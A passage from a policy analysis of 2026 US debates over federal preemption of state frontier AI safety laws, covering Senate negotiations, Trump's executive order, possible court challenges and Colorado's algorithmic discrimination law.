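| Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Floor | States stay free to set stronger safeguards |

### Senator Blackburn's rival bargain

Marsha Blackburn has different conditions for accepting preemption. When her deal with Ted Cruz on the moratorium collapsed in 2025, she said Congress could not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a privacy framework. In March 2026 she released her own draft bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would preempt state laws that conflict with it.

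By June, Blackburn was negotiating a preemption package with the White House. Her spokesperson told Axios that it would include the Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification, and the NO FAKES Act, which concerns digital copies of people's voices and likenesses (*White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws*, 2026). IAPP reported that Trump met Blackburn and Cruz that summer but did not endorse the package. Cruz reportedly doubted it could pass the Senate, though a later report said he would back it.

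None of those three measures would replace a frontier safety framework or an incident report. If the final text preempted only state laws that conflict with it, SB 53 might survive almost intact, since a company can both verify its users' ages and publish a safety framework. A broader clause would preempt the frontier laws in exchange for protections on other subjects.

That bargain could also split the opposition to preemption. ARI credited the defeat of the measure in the defense bill to a coalition that included parents, faith leaders and unions. Parents who had won federal rules for children might have less reason to defend a law on catastrophic risk. House leaders have discussed a similar exchange. In June, IAPP described talks between Brett Guthrie, the chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, and Frank Pallone, its senior Democrat, on a package of child safety rules. Guthrie was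 focused on AI preemption, which was one of the main points on which their parties disagreed.

### The Senate talks

The talks among Thune, Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar come closer to trading state frontier rules for federal ones. In early September 2026, Gold's sources called the senators' bill the only one with a chance of passing before 2027 and expected it within days. The senators have not published a text, so accounts of its terms rely on anonymous sources.

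Stan, relaying a Reuters report, describes three main elements:

- A duty of care would make developers of the most advanced models design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.
- The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.
- Federal law would override state AI laws, though the reports do not specify which.

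The duty of care would go further than any of the three state laws, which let a company release a model regardless of its risk. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that one idea under discussion was to let the Commerce Secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable precautions. Under that approach, the duty would go largely unenforced if the secretary never asked.

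Disagreement over who should test the models slowed the talks. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, aired her concerns publicly on 9 September (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). Cantwell wanted the government to have a larger role in reviewing models, and in October she published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The talks had stalled by the end of September. Cruz told Everett and Gold that he was "frustrated" by the lack of a bipartisan agreement.

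They resumed, and by late October the three senators were close to proposing a bill. Disagreements with Anthropic then put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which relays a Punchbowl News report. Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions and wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks.

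Anthropic's second demand suggests that the Senate draft had a weak disclosure duty or none at all. If so, and if the bill overrode SB 53, federal officials would gain the power to stop a model, but the public would lose the safety frameworks and transparency reports that California requires. Outsiders would then have less information to judge how officials used that power.

The late October report gives the latest known status of the talks. The senators had not introduced a bill by then.

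### The case for a trade

Bullock's main argument is that serious AI regulation, if it becomes necessary, will have to be federal. He thinks AI could have extremely serious national security implications within ten years, and possibly within two. No state has the staff or money to handle them, and the Constitution leaves national security mainly to the federal government. Because an agency can't acquire the necessary expertise in a few months, he thinks Congress should start building it now.

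Bullock sees the biggest practical difference in rulemaking. The Commerce Department could license auditors, set minimum requirements for their work and ban conflicts of interest, which no Illinois agency has clear authority to do. Without such rules, he expects Illinois's auditors to compete on leniency, restrained only by the remote prospect of a lawsuit. New York can write some rules, but he doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise California software companies as closely as a federal department.

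Federal agencies also have access to secret information that states lack. Testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon may require classified knowledge of how such weapons work, which state emergency offices do not normally have. Intelligence agencies may learn of a foreign attempt to steal model weights before the developer does. A state that receives a report of a theft can do little if a foreign government is responsible.

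A statute would also limit improvised action by the executive branch. Bullock expects that, unless Congress gives them a procedure, officials will keep handling dangerous models case by case, as they did with Fable 5. Some opponents of AI regulation dislike that prospect too. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, free-market policy analysts, criticized the Fable order as an "escalation of government intervention", according to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026).

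These are good reasons for a federal law but not, by themselves, for preemption. Congress could fund CAISI, license auditors and set a procedure for emergency orders without preempting SB 53. Preemption is included to win Republican votes and the president's signature. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept it before Trahan agreed. An August commentary in Fortune (2026) urged lawmakers not to let the dispute over preemption derail a framework the country needs. That would require one side to give way, but each regards its position on preemption as essential.

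### The case against

Opponents' best evidence is that states have legislated much faster than Congress. Though he supports federal rules, Bullock concludes that a law good enough for 2026 could stay in place indefinitely, because states could no longer pass a stronger one and Congress might never do so.

Massachusetts legislators have already been considering a proposal for independent evaluations of catastrophic risk every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. That is more often than either the Illinois law or the FRONTIER Act provides for, and a federal ceiling enacted in July 2026 would have ruled it out.

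Federal rulemaking reduces this danger because an agency can tighten its requirements without a new statute, but whether it does depends on who runs it. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. A secretary could license no auditors, set weak minimum standards and rarely seek penalties. Under a federal ceiling, California could not respond with its own stricter rules, though its attorney general could still sue under the federal law if the statute allowed it.

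Bullock answers that even a badly enforced law gives later officials powers they would otherwise lack, and that further evidence of danger might change the administration's mind. This is a reasonable argument for a federal statute, but a less persuasive one for giving up state laws in the meantime, since a model might cause a disaster during the years of weak enforcement.

### Matching preemption to federal duties

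Bullock proposes "one-to-one preemption", in which Congress preempts each kind of state rule only if it creates a federal replacement. A robust federal audit program would end state requirements for audits of catastrophic risk, but New York would keep its register of owners unless Congress created a federal one. State laws on chatbots for children would stay in force because a frontier safety bill would not replace them.

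Bullock's case for narrow preemption is political as well as legal. Parents' groups have no reason to give up child safety laws for a bill that contains no child safety rules, so a broad clause creates opposition that a narrow one would avoid. He thought an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would support the June draft, or at least stop opposing it, if its preemption were clearly this narrow. The July bill came much closer to his model and was received more warmly, which partly supports his view.

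A federal standard could cover the same subjects as the state laws and still be weaker, for example by setting a longer incident reporting deadline than New York's. There could also be a period with neither state nor federal duties if preemption started before the federal duties did. To make the exchange equal, Congress would also have to compare the content of each federal duty with that of the state duty it replaced, and keep the state rule in force until the federal one was working.

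Lock-in would remain a problem even under one-for-one preemption. States could act on dangers that Congress has ignored, but they would be bound by the federal agency's requirements on audits. It would help if the preemption expired on a set date and the federal program did not, because companies would then have to persuade Congress to keep the federal program as the only one.

### How the November elections changed the bargaining

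Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Cruz will lose the chairmanship of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Cantwell, who thought the Senate talks gave the government too small a role, is in line to succeed him. Democrats can already block a preemption bill in the Senate, and from January they will also decide which bills get hearings and votes.

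This makes preemption without a federal standard very unlikely in the next Congress. It also weakens Cruz's position in the lame-duck session, since Democrats who dislike his terms can wait a few weeks and write their own. The states lose nothing in the meantime, because the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January unless Congress acts first.

Trump's veto limits what Democrats can do with their majorities. To override it, they would need two-thirds of the votes in each house, including those of many Republicans. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to push the new Congress toward lighter rules. That is plausible for any bill that becomes law, but Democrats might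 prefer no bill to a light one, especially if the light one displaced state laws.

Deadlock therefore favors supporters of the state laws, and developers who want relief from those laws will have to offer more than they did in June. Even before the elections, Hashim argued in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that every stronger state law improved safety advocates' position in federal negotiations. He thought opponents of regulation might already have missed the best deal they would get.

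But deadlock would leave Democrats without some powers they want, because no state can run classified tests or order a model off the market nationwide. A federal law with those powers needs Trump's signature or a veto-proof majority, and preemption is one of the few things Democrats could offer him in return. Trahan's proposal to turn the FRONTIER Act into a floor, made 16 days after the election, would withdraw that offer. The timing is consistent with Democrats expecting to bargain from strength, but it is unknown whether Trump would sign a floor.

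## Challenging frontier laws through the courts and federal agencies

Even if Congress stays deadlocked, opponents of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 can challenge them in court or look to federal agencies to act against them. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the government to try both. A year later, there is no known federal lawsuit, funding cut or agency rule against any of the three laws. The most serious legal threat is probably a First Amendment challenge, which a company could bring without the government's help.

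### Why the executive order voids nothing

Trump's order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), instructs federal officials but does not declare any state law invalid. Trump had no power to do that, because a president's order can override state law only if the Constitution or a federal statute gives the president that power, and neither did here.

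The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had directed state courts to follow an International Court of Justice ruling and review the convictions of certain Mexican prisoners. The Court held that his memorandum did not bind Texas, even though the United States had a treaty obligation to comply with the ruling. Trump's AI order has a weaker legal basis, since it cites no particular statute or treaty that would let him displace state AI laws.

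The order commits the administration to work with Congress on a national standard, and it directed two advisers to draft the proposal that became the March 2026 framework. Until Congress acts, agencies are to use five tools against "onerous" state laws.

The order names only one state law, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. But one passage closely fits frontier safety laws, directing the Commerce Department to identify laws that may make developers "disclose or report information in a manner that would violate the First Amendment".

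### The Justice Department's task force

The attorney general created the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) on 9 January 2026. Under Trump's order, its only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of minimal regulation. It can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is unlawful for some other reason.

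In April the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado. It argued that Colorado's law violated the Equal Protection Clause, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. It also said that laws like Colorado's force models to "produce false results or promote ideological bias". Neither complaint fits the frontier laws, which don't concern discrimination or require a model to give particular answers.

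The department would also find it harder to get a frontier law into court. Federal civil rights law lets it join private lawsuits over racial and certain other kinds of discrimination, but not a company's lawsuit over compelled speech. It could file a brief supporting the company or bring its own suit against the state. Jung, writing for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF), notes that cases the department brings on its own are more difficult. When it sued Arizona over immigration in 2010, it could point to detailed federal immigration statutes. No federal statute regulates catastrophic AI risk in a way that SB 53 would contradict.

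A developer wouldn't have this problem, because it could assert its own rights. Cooper and colleagues thought the Colorado case could encourage challenges to other state AI laws. But Anthropic has endorsed SB 53 and OpenAI has endorsed the states' common framework, so two of the companies best placed to sue would have to challenge laws they have praised. xAI, or a trade association suing on behalf of its members, is a more likely plaintiff.

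Lawsuits also challenge one law at a time, as Jung points out. Opponents could cite a ruling against SB 53 when challenging the New York and Illinois laws, which share much of its wording, but federal courts in those states would not have to follow the ruling.

### The Commerce Department's list

Trump gave the Commerce Department until 11 March 2026 to publish its list of onerous state laws. On 19 February, two House Republicans, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, urged the department to include the RAISE Act and Colorado's law, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. In their letter, published by Evans's office, they argued that general laws already protect consumers from many AI risks.

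The letter predates New York's chapter amendment, so any complaint about the RAISE Act's original ban on releasing dangerous models would no longer apply to the law that takes effect in January.

Jung wrote that the department missed its deadline and had still not published a list as of 22 June. The order uses the list to decide which states lose broadband money and when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must act, but a listing would not stop a state from enforcing its law.

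### Funding conditions

The broadband money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress funded with $42.5 billion. About $21 billion was left over after the Trump administration changed the program, according to Fierce Network. As far as federal law allows, the order makes states with listed AI laws ineligible for "non-deployment funds", meaning leftover money not needed to build the planned networks.

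In March, the Commerce agency that runs the program postponed its guidance on the money (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). In September, it announced that states could use at least some of the money to connect places the first round missed (Route Fifty, *States can spend leftover BEAD funds to connect missed locations, NTIA says*, 2026). If the agency applied the AI condition to this second round, California could argue that connecting homes is deployment and that the order restricts only non-deployment funds. Under the order, a state also can't lose money until the Commerce Department has listed its law.

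The condition would also face a larger legal problem. Congress controls federal spending, so an agency can attach conditions to a grant only if a statute allows it. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court held that such conditions must be clear and related to the purpose of the money. The 2021 broadband statute does not mention state AI laws. To supply a connection, the order requires the agency to explain how fragmented AI regulation threatens applications that need fast networks. That argument is strained when applied to SB 53, which does not regulate AI applications and has little to do with rural internet access.

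The order also directs agencies to consider attaching AI conditions to their other discretionary grants. A state with an offending law could still qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period. If California signed one covering SB 53, the act would remain law, but developers could ignore it with little risk. California could instead turn down the grant and keep enforcing the act.

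### The FCC and the FTC

The FCC's assignment is the closest in subject to the frontier laws. Its chairman must open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal "reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would preempt conflicting state laws. The deadline is 90 days after Commerce publishes its list. Commerce had not done so by June, which Jung said then had left the FCC "in limbo".

Opening an FCC proceeding would not affect any state law. A final rule could preempt SB 53, but only if Congress had given the FCC authority over AI developers. The FCC regulates communication by wire and radio, which does not include training a model. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the commission could not impose a blanket ban on state net neutrality rules after disclaiming its own authority to impose such rules. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation*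 also cites a 2016 case in which an appeals court overturned the FCC's attempt to preempt two states' limits on city-run broadband networks.

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) argued in a proposed policy statement that a company could be deceiving consumers if it secretly makes its AI system pursue ideological goals at the expense of accuracy. According to the FTC, a state law such as Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with the federal scheme. The comment period closed on 31 July, and no final version is known.

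None of the three frontier laws requires a developer to distort a model's answers. A company might argue that SB 53 does so indirectly, because the law requires the company to follow its own framework, which might commit it to training a model to refuse questions about biological weapons. But a refusal is not a false answer. The FTC's theory is also about hidden objectives, and SB 53 requires the company to publish its framework.

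Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) similarly concludes that state laws requiring transparency or risk management can arguably coexist with truthful disclosures to users. The firm adds that the FTC could argue that a state law obstructs the purpose of federal law by pressing developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose. That argument is much stronger against a discrimination law than against a duty to report stolen model weights. Courts would also not have to adopt the FTC's view of preemption, because a policy statement only explains how the agency reads its statute.

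### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden that commerce, even when Congress has passed no law. Opponents of state AI laws invoke this rule, called the dormant Commerce Clause, because AI companies usually offer the same model nationwide.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made it much harder to win the argument that a state may not control business practices beyond its borders. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states, so the ban forced farmers elsewhere to change their barns or lose the California market. Pork producers challenged the ban on that ground, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected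 a general rule against state laws that have the practical effect of controlling business in other states.

The producers also argued that the law failed the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) because its costs to interstate commerce clearly outweighed its local benefits. They lost on that point by one vote, and the five justices in the majority did not agree on why. Some thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden on interstate commerce. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought they had plausibly alleged one, but that judges could not weigh economic costs against a moral interest in animal welfare. The balancing test remains in force because six justices supported keeping it.

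Suppose a Texas developer sells a chatbot across the country, including in California. SB 53 requires it to publish a safety framework, but the same duty applies to its competitors in San Francisco, so the law does not favor local companies. Writing the framework in Texas is the kind of out-of-state effect that *Ross* allows. The cost is small compared with rebuilding the barns at issue in *Ross*, especially since several large developers published frameworks before SB 53. A court applying the balancing test would have to weigh that cost against California's interest in preventing mass deaths.

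The Texas company would have a better argument if it had no customers, staff or computers in California. The pork law regulated sales within the state, whereas SB 53's definition of a frontier developer does not mention California. Read literally, the act would require this company to report an accident in a Texas data center to California. A court would probably avoid this problem by applying the act only to companies that do business in California, as all the largest developers do. New York's ownership filing is less of a problem because it covers only companies working with frontier models in the state.

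The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, argues that the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine is "far from dormant" even though the Supreme Court has narrowed it. That is true in general, but the doctrine offers weak grounds for challenging the frontier laws. Those grounds would be stronger if the states' duties diverged so far that one company needed a different audit or safety process for each state.

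### Compelled disclosure and the First Amendment

The First Amendment protects companies from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. When a state dictates the content of speech, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

Courts are more lenient toward mandatory product labels and similar disclosures. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can require a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate state interest and not unduly burdensome. *Zauderer* concerned misleading advertising, but several appeals courts have extended the rule to disclosures about health and safety.

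Whether SB 53 would survive a First Amendment challenge depends largely on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a decision by the federal appeals court that covers California. The case concerned a state law that required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and the attorney general would publish the reports. A trial judge treated the reports as factual disclosure and declined to block the law. The appeals court applied strict scrutiny instead and held that the reporting provisions probably violated the First Amendment. California later agreed in a settlement not to enforce them.

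A safety framework partly resembles those reports, because both laws make a company explain to the public how it handles a contested danger. "Catastrophic risk" is the legislature's category, and a developer may think that loss of control over AI is science fiction. California could answer that SB 53 lets the developer say so, but the social media law also let a company report that it had no policy on hate speech, and the court still found compelled speech.

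The difference in subject matter helps California more. The social media reports concerned which opinions a platform would allow, and the court stressed how politically charged those categories were. A framework mostly describes how a manufacturer tests and secures its product. The court also accepted that a company's description of its existing policies might count as commercial speech, but it treated the company's opinions about those policies and reasons for them differently. A framework contains both, since "We test every model for help with nerve agents" describes a practice, while an explanation of why a given level of ability is dangerous is closer to an opinion.

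The duty to publish summaries of risk assessments is more open to legal challenge than the duty to publish the framework, because it requires a company to judge whether its product could contribute to a disaster. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same appeals court ruled against a California duty to assess whether online services could expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce that risk. Those assessments went to the attorney general on request and were not for publication, so confidentiality alone is not enough for a disclosure duty to survive a challenge. California would reply that those assessments concerned lawful speech that children might see, while SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

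If a court applied strict scrutiny to the summaries, California could easily show a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths, but it would find it harder to show that the requirement is narrowly tailored. Under SB 53, developers already send the state confidential assessments of internal-use risk, so a developer could argue that confidential reports would also be enough for released models. California would have to show that customers and outside researchers need the information too. It could point out that its emergency office has few AI experts and no power under the act to demand further evidence.

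The ranking below roughly orders the main disclosure duties by how vulnerable they are to legal challenge. It is inferred from cases about other industries, since no court is known to have ruled on a frontier safety law.

| Duty | What the company must disclose | Who sees it | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk summaries for new models | Its judgment of a model's catastrophic risk | The public | Highest |
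| Frontier AI framework | Its practices, with some of its reasons | The public | High for the reasons, lower for the practices |
| Internal-use summaries | Its judgment of risk from models used in-house | State officials | Moderate |
| Basic facts about new models | Release date, languages, intended uses | The public | Low |
| Critical safety incident reports | The date and a short account of an event | State officials | Lowest |

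Incident reporting requirements are the safest from a compelled-speech challenge because the reports record events. Companies have long had to tell regulators about dangerous products and workplace deaths, and courts rarely treat such reports as compelled opinion. SB 53's deception category is more open to objection than its other categories because it requires a developer to judge whether a model's conduct materially increased catastrophic risk.

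The administration would have some difficulty making the First Amendment argument against the states. Arnold & Porter expects companies to object to the FTC's own proposal on similar grounds, arguing that it would make them describe their models' objectives in terms set by the government. The FTC would probably reply that it is only policing misleading commercial statements. A state could defend SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk in much the same way, but not the law's duty to publish risk assessments.

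Because SB 53 is severable, a court could strike down the published risk summaries and leave incident reporting in force.

### Voluntary federal testing

A company that lets CAISI test its models, or joins the pre-release reviews under the June 2026 order, still has to obey state law. The Supreme Court held in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020) that preemption must come from the Constitution or a federal law, not from the enforcement preferences of federal officials. A voluntary program also creates no direct conflict with state law, since a developer can give the government early access to a model and still publish a transparency report at release.

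The federal government's choice of a voluntary program also does not by itself prevent states from going further. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the family of a woman killed by a boat propeller to sue the engine maker under state law, even though the Coast Guard had studied propeller guards and decided not to require them. A federal agency can sometimes preempt state rules by deciding that an activity should stay unregulated, but only if it has statutory authority to make that decision. The June order disclaims any authority to license AI models.

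WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to check that any voluntary commitments are consistent with their obligations under state and local law.

A testing agreement could still displace part of SB 53 through the act's exception for conflicting federal contracts. For example, if CAISI's agreement barred a developer from disclosing its test results, the developer could leave them out of its public summary. The exception would cover much more if federal agencies wrote contracts that barred developers from disclosing any safety tests. California could then argue that such terms were meant to evade state law rather than protect secrets, but SB 53 does not require the federal agency to justify them.

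## Frontier safety laws and algorithmic discrimination laws as targets

Preemption campaigns have targeted two kinds of state AI law: frontier safety laws and algorithmic discrimination laws. Algorithmic discrimination laws govern how businesses use AI to decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. The best-known example, which Colorado passed in 2024, is the only state law named in President Trump's December 2025 order.

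The two kinds of law apply to very different companies. SB 53 covers five to eight developers by Brookings's count, while Colorado's law would have covered almost any bank, landlord or large employer in the state that let software influence such decisions. Different groups therefore want each kind preempted, and a preemption clause that satisfies one group may not help another.

### Colorado's 2024 AI Act

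Suppose a Denver hospital used AI software to rank applicants for nursing jobs. Under Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), that use would have made the software a "high-risk" system, however little computing power its developer had used to train it. The hospital would have had to:

- use reasonable care to protect applicants from foreseeable discrimination by the software
- run a risk-management program and assess the software's impact at least once a year
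- tell applicants about the software before it influenced a decision
- give rejected applicants the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, to a human reviewer if feasible
- tell the state attorney general within 90 days if it discovered that the software had discriminated.

The software's developer would have had its own duty of reasonable care and would have had to give the hospital documentation on the training data, known limitations and tests for bias. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a court would have presumed that a company had used reasonable care if it met the act's specific requirements, unless the state proved otherwise. The act exempted some businesses with fewer than 50 employees from the risk program and the assessments. Penalties could reach $20,000 per violation, according to the law firm Baker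 Botts (2026).

Colorado's law required organizations such as hospitals to use reasonable care, but California's SB 53 places no equivalent duty on AI developers such as OpenAI.

### The delay, the lawsuit and the replacement

Colorado Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the act in May 2024 but warned that it could deter competition. KUNC (2026) reports that Polis and five other prominent Democrats, including Attorney General Phil Weiser, raised concerns about it. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Polis had also supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws, according to Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* (2025).

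xAI sued to block the act on 9 April 2026. The complaint, xAI (2026), quotes Weiser, the official it was suing, as having called the law "really problematic". One of its claims was that the act violated the First Amendment by making xAI change how it trained its chatbot, Grok, and what Grok told users.

The act exempted general chatbots unless they were a substantial factor in one of the covered decisions, so it would mostly have applied to xAI when a customer used Grok for a task like screening job applicants. But the exemption required a chatbot to have a usage policy banning discriminatory or harmful content, which gave xAI's speech argument some support.

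On 24 April the Justice Department moved to join the case, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups, such as races or sexes, and by exempting efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination from its definition of discrimination. The exception was an obvious target because it treated some racial preferences more leniently than others, although it did not make such efforts legal under other civil rights laws.

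Three days later a magistrate judge paused enforcement, granting a request that xAI and Colorado had made together (HR Dive, 2026). The judge did not rule on whether the act was constitutional, so Jung overstates the result by counting it as the first legal victory for the department's AI task force.

The legislature then replaced the act with SB 189. Lawmakers introduced the bill on 1 May and finished passing it on 12 May, and Polis signed it two days later. The vote was 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. The lawsuit probably hastened the change, but it wasn't the only cause, since a working group that Polis had convened published a proposed replacement in March, before xAI sued.

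SB 189 removes every reference to algorithmic discrimination, CFO Dive notes, and also removes the duty of reasonable care. From 1 January 2027, the Denver hospital will have to tell applicants that it uses the software, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). If the software contributes to a rejection, the hospital must explain the software's role within 30 days. Applicants can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider. The developer must still document the software's intended uses, training data and limitations. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix any fixable violation before suing.

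The replacement removed the provisions the Justice Department had attacked but did not end the case. The April order allowed xAI to file a new challenge within 28 days of a replacement law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The case was still open on 1 June, according to Gibson's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026). Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an unsigned explainer from late October, described the court fight as ongoing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that the challenge could delay SB 189's start date.

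### What the administration objected to

The administration's public case against state AI laws was mainly ideological. Trump's order, published in the Federal Register, says that states are making companies "embed ideological bias within models" and that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results". When the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit, Harmeet Dhillon, head of its civil rights division, said more bluntly that such laws make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

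The complaint about false results has some basis. A lender whose accurate model rejected one group more often than another might have adjusted the model's scores to avoid legal trouble. But Colorado's act, which did not prescribe any particular result, covered only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact. Discrimination law often lets a business use an accurate test if it can show a need for it.

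None of this applies to frontier safety laws, and the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, makes the same distinction. Its paper *An America First Federal AI Framework* supports federal action against "Colorado-style ideological mandates" but says Congress should preserve or strengthen transparency rules. It recommends that AI companies publicly disclose significant security incidents and their tests for capabilities that could threaten national security, which are duties close to those in SB 53.

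But the White House also targeted frontier safety laws. A draft of the order leaked on 19 November 2025 (Bullock, 2025, *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*). The draft criticized Colorado's law and also California's, which it called a "complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law" based on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk. It blamed such laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", an attempt by established companies to use regulation against competitors. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had publicly accused Anthropic of much the same thing that October.

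The final order dropped the criticism of California. It also added exemptions to the planned legislation for subjects such as child safety, and the law firm Gibson Dunn (2025) attributes these exemptions to pressure from Republican states such as Florida. That pressure doesn't explain why the criticism of California was dropped, and the White House gave no reason. But the final order kept the draft's instruction to look for unconstitutional disclosure laws, so the White House probably still had SB 53 in mind.

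In early 2026, the White House also pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). The bill would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans, so a complaint about "woke" AI could hardly explain the White House's opposition.

### What business groups objected to

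Business groups outside the AI industry care more about Colorado's kind of law because their members would have to follow it. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce uses Colorado's 2024 act as his main example of what a patchwork of state laws would cost. He cites a projection by the Common Sense Institute, a free-enterprise think tank, that the state would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in economic output under the act. Colorado repealed the act before it took effect, so the projection can't be tested. It also doesn't apply to SB 53, which puts no duties on hospitals or banks.

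More than 40 groups, including the tech trade groups NetChoice and the Consumer Technology Association, asked Congress in January 2026 for temporary preemption. Their letter, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), names no state law. It argues that state rules are "broad, vague, and inconsistent" and that small companies can't absorb the costs. Those criticisms fit Colorado's 2024 act much better than the frontier laws, which exempt small companies from their heavier duties. But the letter also objects that a few states could set national standards, and California, New York and Illinois have come close to doing that for frontier models.

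Leaving the laws unnamed helped keep the coalition together. A retailer worried about hiring software and an AI investor worried about safety audits could support the same letter without agreeing on which laws Congress should override.

Some politicians did name both kinds, as Representatives Evans and Langworthy did in their February letter to the Commerce Department.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

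The most expensive attack on a frontier safety law was an election campaign against Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly. When Bores ran for Congress in Manhattan, a network of super PACs called Leading the Future made him its top target. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The network's donors include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

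His AI legislation "angered" the network, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). The network had spent more than $8 million against him by the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*.

This is better evidence of what some AI investors and executives wanted than of what OpenAI wanted. OpenAI had endorsed the states' common framework by then, although its co-founder was funding a campaign against one of that framework's authors. Large developers also may not share some of investors' reasons for opposing frontier laws. For example, a startup might be exempt from most duties in today's laws but fear that lawmakers will return to the spending test in Bores's original bill.

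Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Democrat, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, backed Lasher, as did a super PAC funded by Michael Bloomberg that spent $10 million on the race, so it is hard to tell how much Leading the Future's ads mattered. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that the ads had helped Bores, who was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin favors AI regulation, which gave him reason to see it that way, but Leading the Future did not celebrate the result. Its co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep backing supporters of a national framework.

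Bores had warned that the spending would deter other politicians from regulating AI, but it doesn't seem to have deterred Fiefia. That same week, Fiefia won his race for the Utah state Senate after openly criticizing AI money in politics, and he said he would keep working on AI policy.

Fortune (2026), citing a count by Transformer, reported in late June that groups favoring AI safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections, while groups favoring lighter regulation had spent $22 million. Fortune concluded that AI companies had received very little in return.

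### How the emphasis moved after Mythos

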